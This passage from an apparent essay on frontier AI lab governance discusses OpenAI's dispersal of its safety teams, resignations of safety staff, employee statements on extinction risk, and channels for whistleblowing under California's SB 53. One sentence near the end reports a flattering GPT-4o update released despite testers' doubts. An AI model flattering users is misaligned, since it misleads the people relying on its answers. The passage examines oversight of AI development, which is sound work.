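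Both sides agree on much of the new arrangement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that separate senior staff now lead work on areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and the dispute is partly over whether several leaders under one executive still make up a team.

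The arrangement matters because someone must be able to say that the total risk is too high, even when each specialist finds their own part acceptable. Constantin's original article, written before OpenAI's denial, argued that no single team now had a full view of the risks. That would resemble the structural secrecy Vaughan found at NASA. But Jain could still combine the specialists' findings, and moving specialists closer to the people who build models might help them object earlier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment results, so safety findings could still stop a launch.

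OpenAI has broken up three earlier safety teams, according to The Next Web: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Repeated reorganization can weaken an organization's memory, because the people who know why it chose a limit may no longer work together when someone proposes to change it.

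Several more safety and ethics leaders left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. But Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the head of revenue was leaving too. Without departure figures for the whole company, we can't tell whether safety staff were leaving unusually fast.

### People who left and people who stayed

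David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. This doesn't quite answer his complaint, because better controls would improve OpenAI's methods, but staff might still be unable to question what the controls are for.

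A month earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he warned of human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. NPR reports that the Hugging Face breach contributed to his resignation. Coxon criticized the choice to keep building such models under current conditions, which is a question about goals. We can't tell from his resignation whether he could have made the same criticism and kept his job.

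The same newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. He was still an employee at the time, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates alarming statements from its staff. But this one is fairly easy to tolerate, because Anthropic's chief executive also warns of disaster. It would be better evidence if a current employee publicly argued that Anthropic should stop training new models and kept their job and influence.

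The July statement on slowing AI development has a similar limitation. Mowshowitz reproduces a count from soon after its publication, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so these shares are rough. The differences may reflect how free people felt to speak, but they may also reflect how many worried about AI or how many friends the organizers had at each company. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so signing it was hardly dissent there.

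Some signatories added blunter comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Wang had coined the statement's term "pacing", but her support for the idea can't by itself explain her dismissal, because Jain and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed.

People who leave are also a poor sample of the staff. Suppose 10 of Larkfield's 200 safety employees leave in a year, and 6 of them say publicly that the company ignores danger. If none of the 190 who stayed agree, the critics make up 3% of the original staff. If half of those who stayed agree but keep quiet, the share is

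(6 + 95) / 200 = 50.5%.

Outsiders would see the same six resignations in both cases. Silence is just as hard to interpret, because staff who say nothing may be satisfied or afraid. An anonymous survey run by someone outside the company would be much more informative than another resignation letter.

### Channels for reporting and for disagreeing

In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier labs published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with a company's board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

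That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were "increasingly marginalized". The complaint in the 2026 letter had therefore been made before, although in both cases it came from people who had left the company.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, so it can question how much risk the company accepts. But its members are OpenAI leaders, and it doesn't make the final decision. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy.

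An employee who files a noncompliance report takes the policy as given. If a Larkfield employee reports that the outside team had only 120 of its promised 200 hours, the company can restore the missing 80 and bring practice back in line with its policy. An employee who thinks 200 hours was never enough has no breach to report, and needs a forum where managers have to answer that argument.

To question the goals, staff also need to know what the company has promised. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised". The Preparedness Framework was public, so this can't have been true of every commitment. But employees who can't see how the company carries out its policy will find it hard to argue that the policy is inadequate.

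California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

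The law doesn't list independent evaluators or journalists among the protected recipients, so it gives little direct help to someone in Korbak's position. It is also better suited to reporting a particular danger than to arguing that the company's priorities are wrong.

There is little public evidence that any of these channels has changed a major decision. This doesn't show that the channels fail, because an anonymous report may succeed without anyone outside the lab hearing of it. In one known case, OpenAI released a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 despite its testers' doubts.

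The clearest case of an employee successfully questioning a lab's goal is Karnofsky's year-long effort to get Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. In his published account, he circulated drafts and answered objections, which looks much like Model II. But working on the policy was his job, so his success doesn't show that an engineer on another team could do the same. An employee who wanted Anthropic to take on a burdensome promise, rather than drop one, might also have had a harder time persuading the company.
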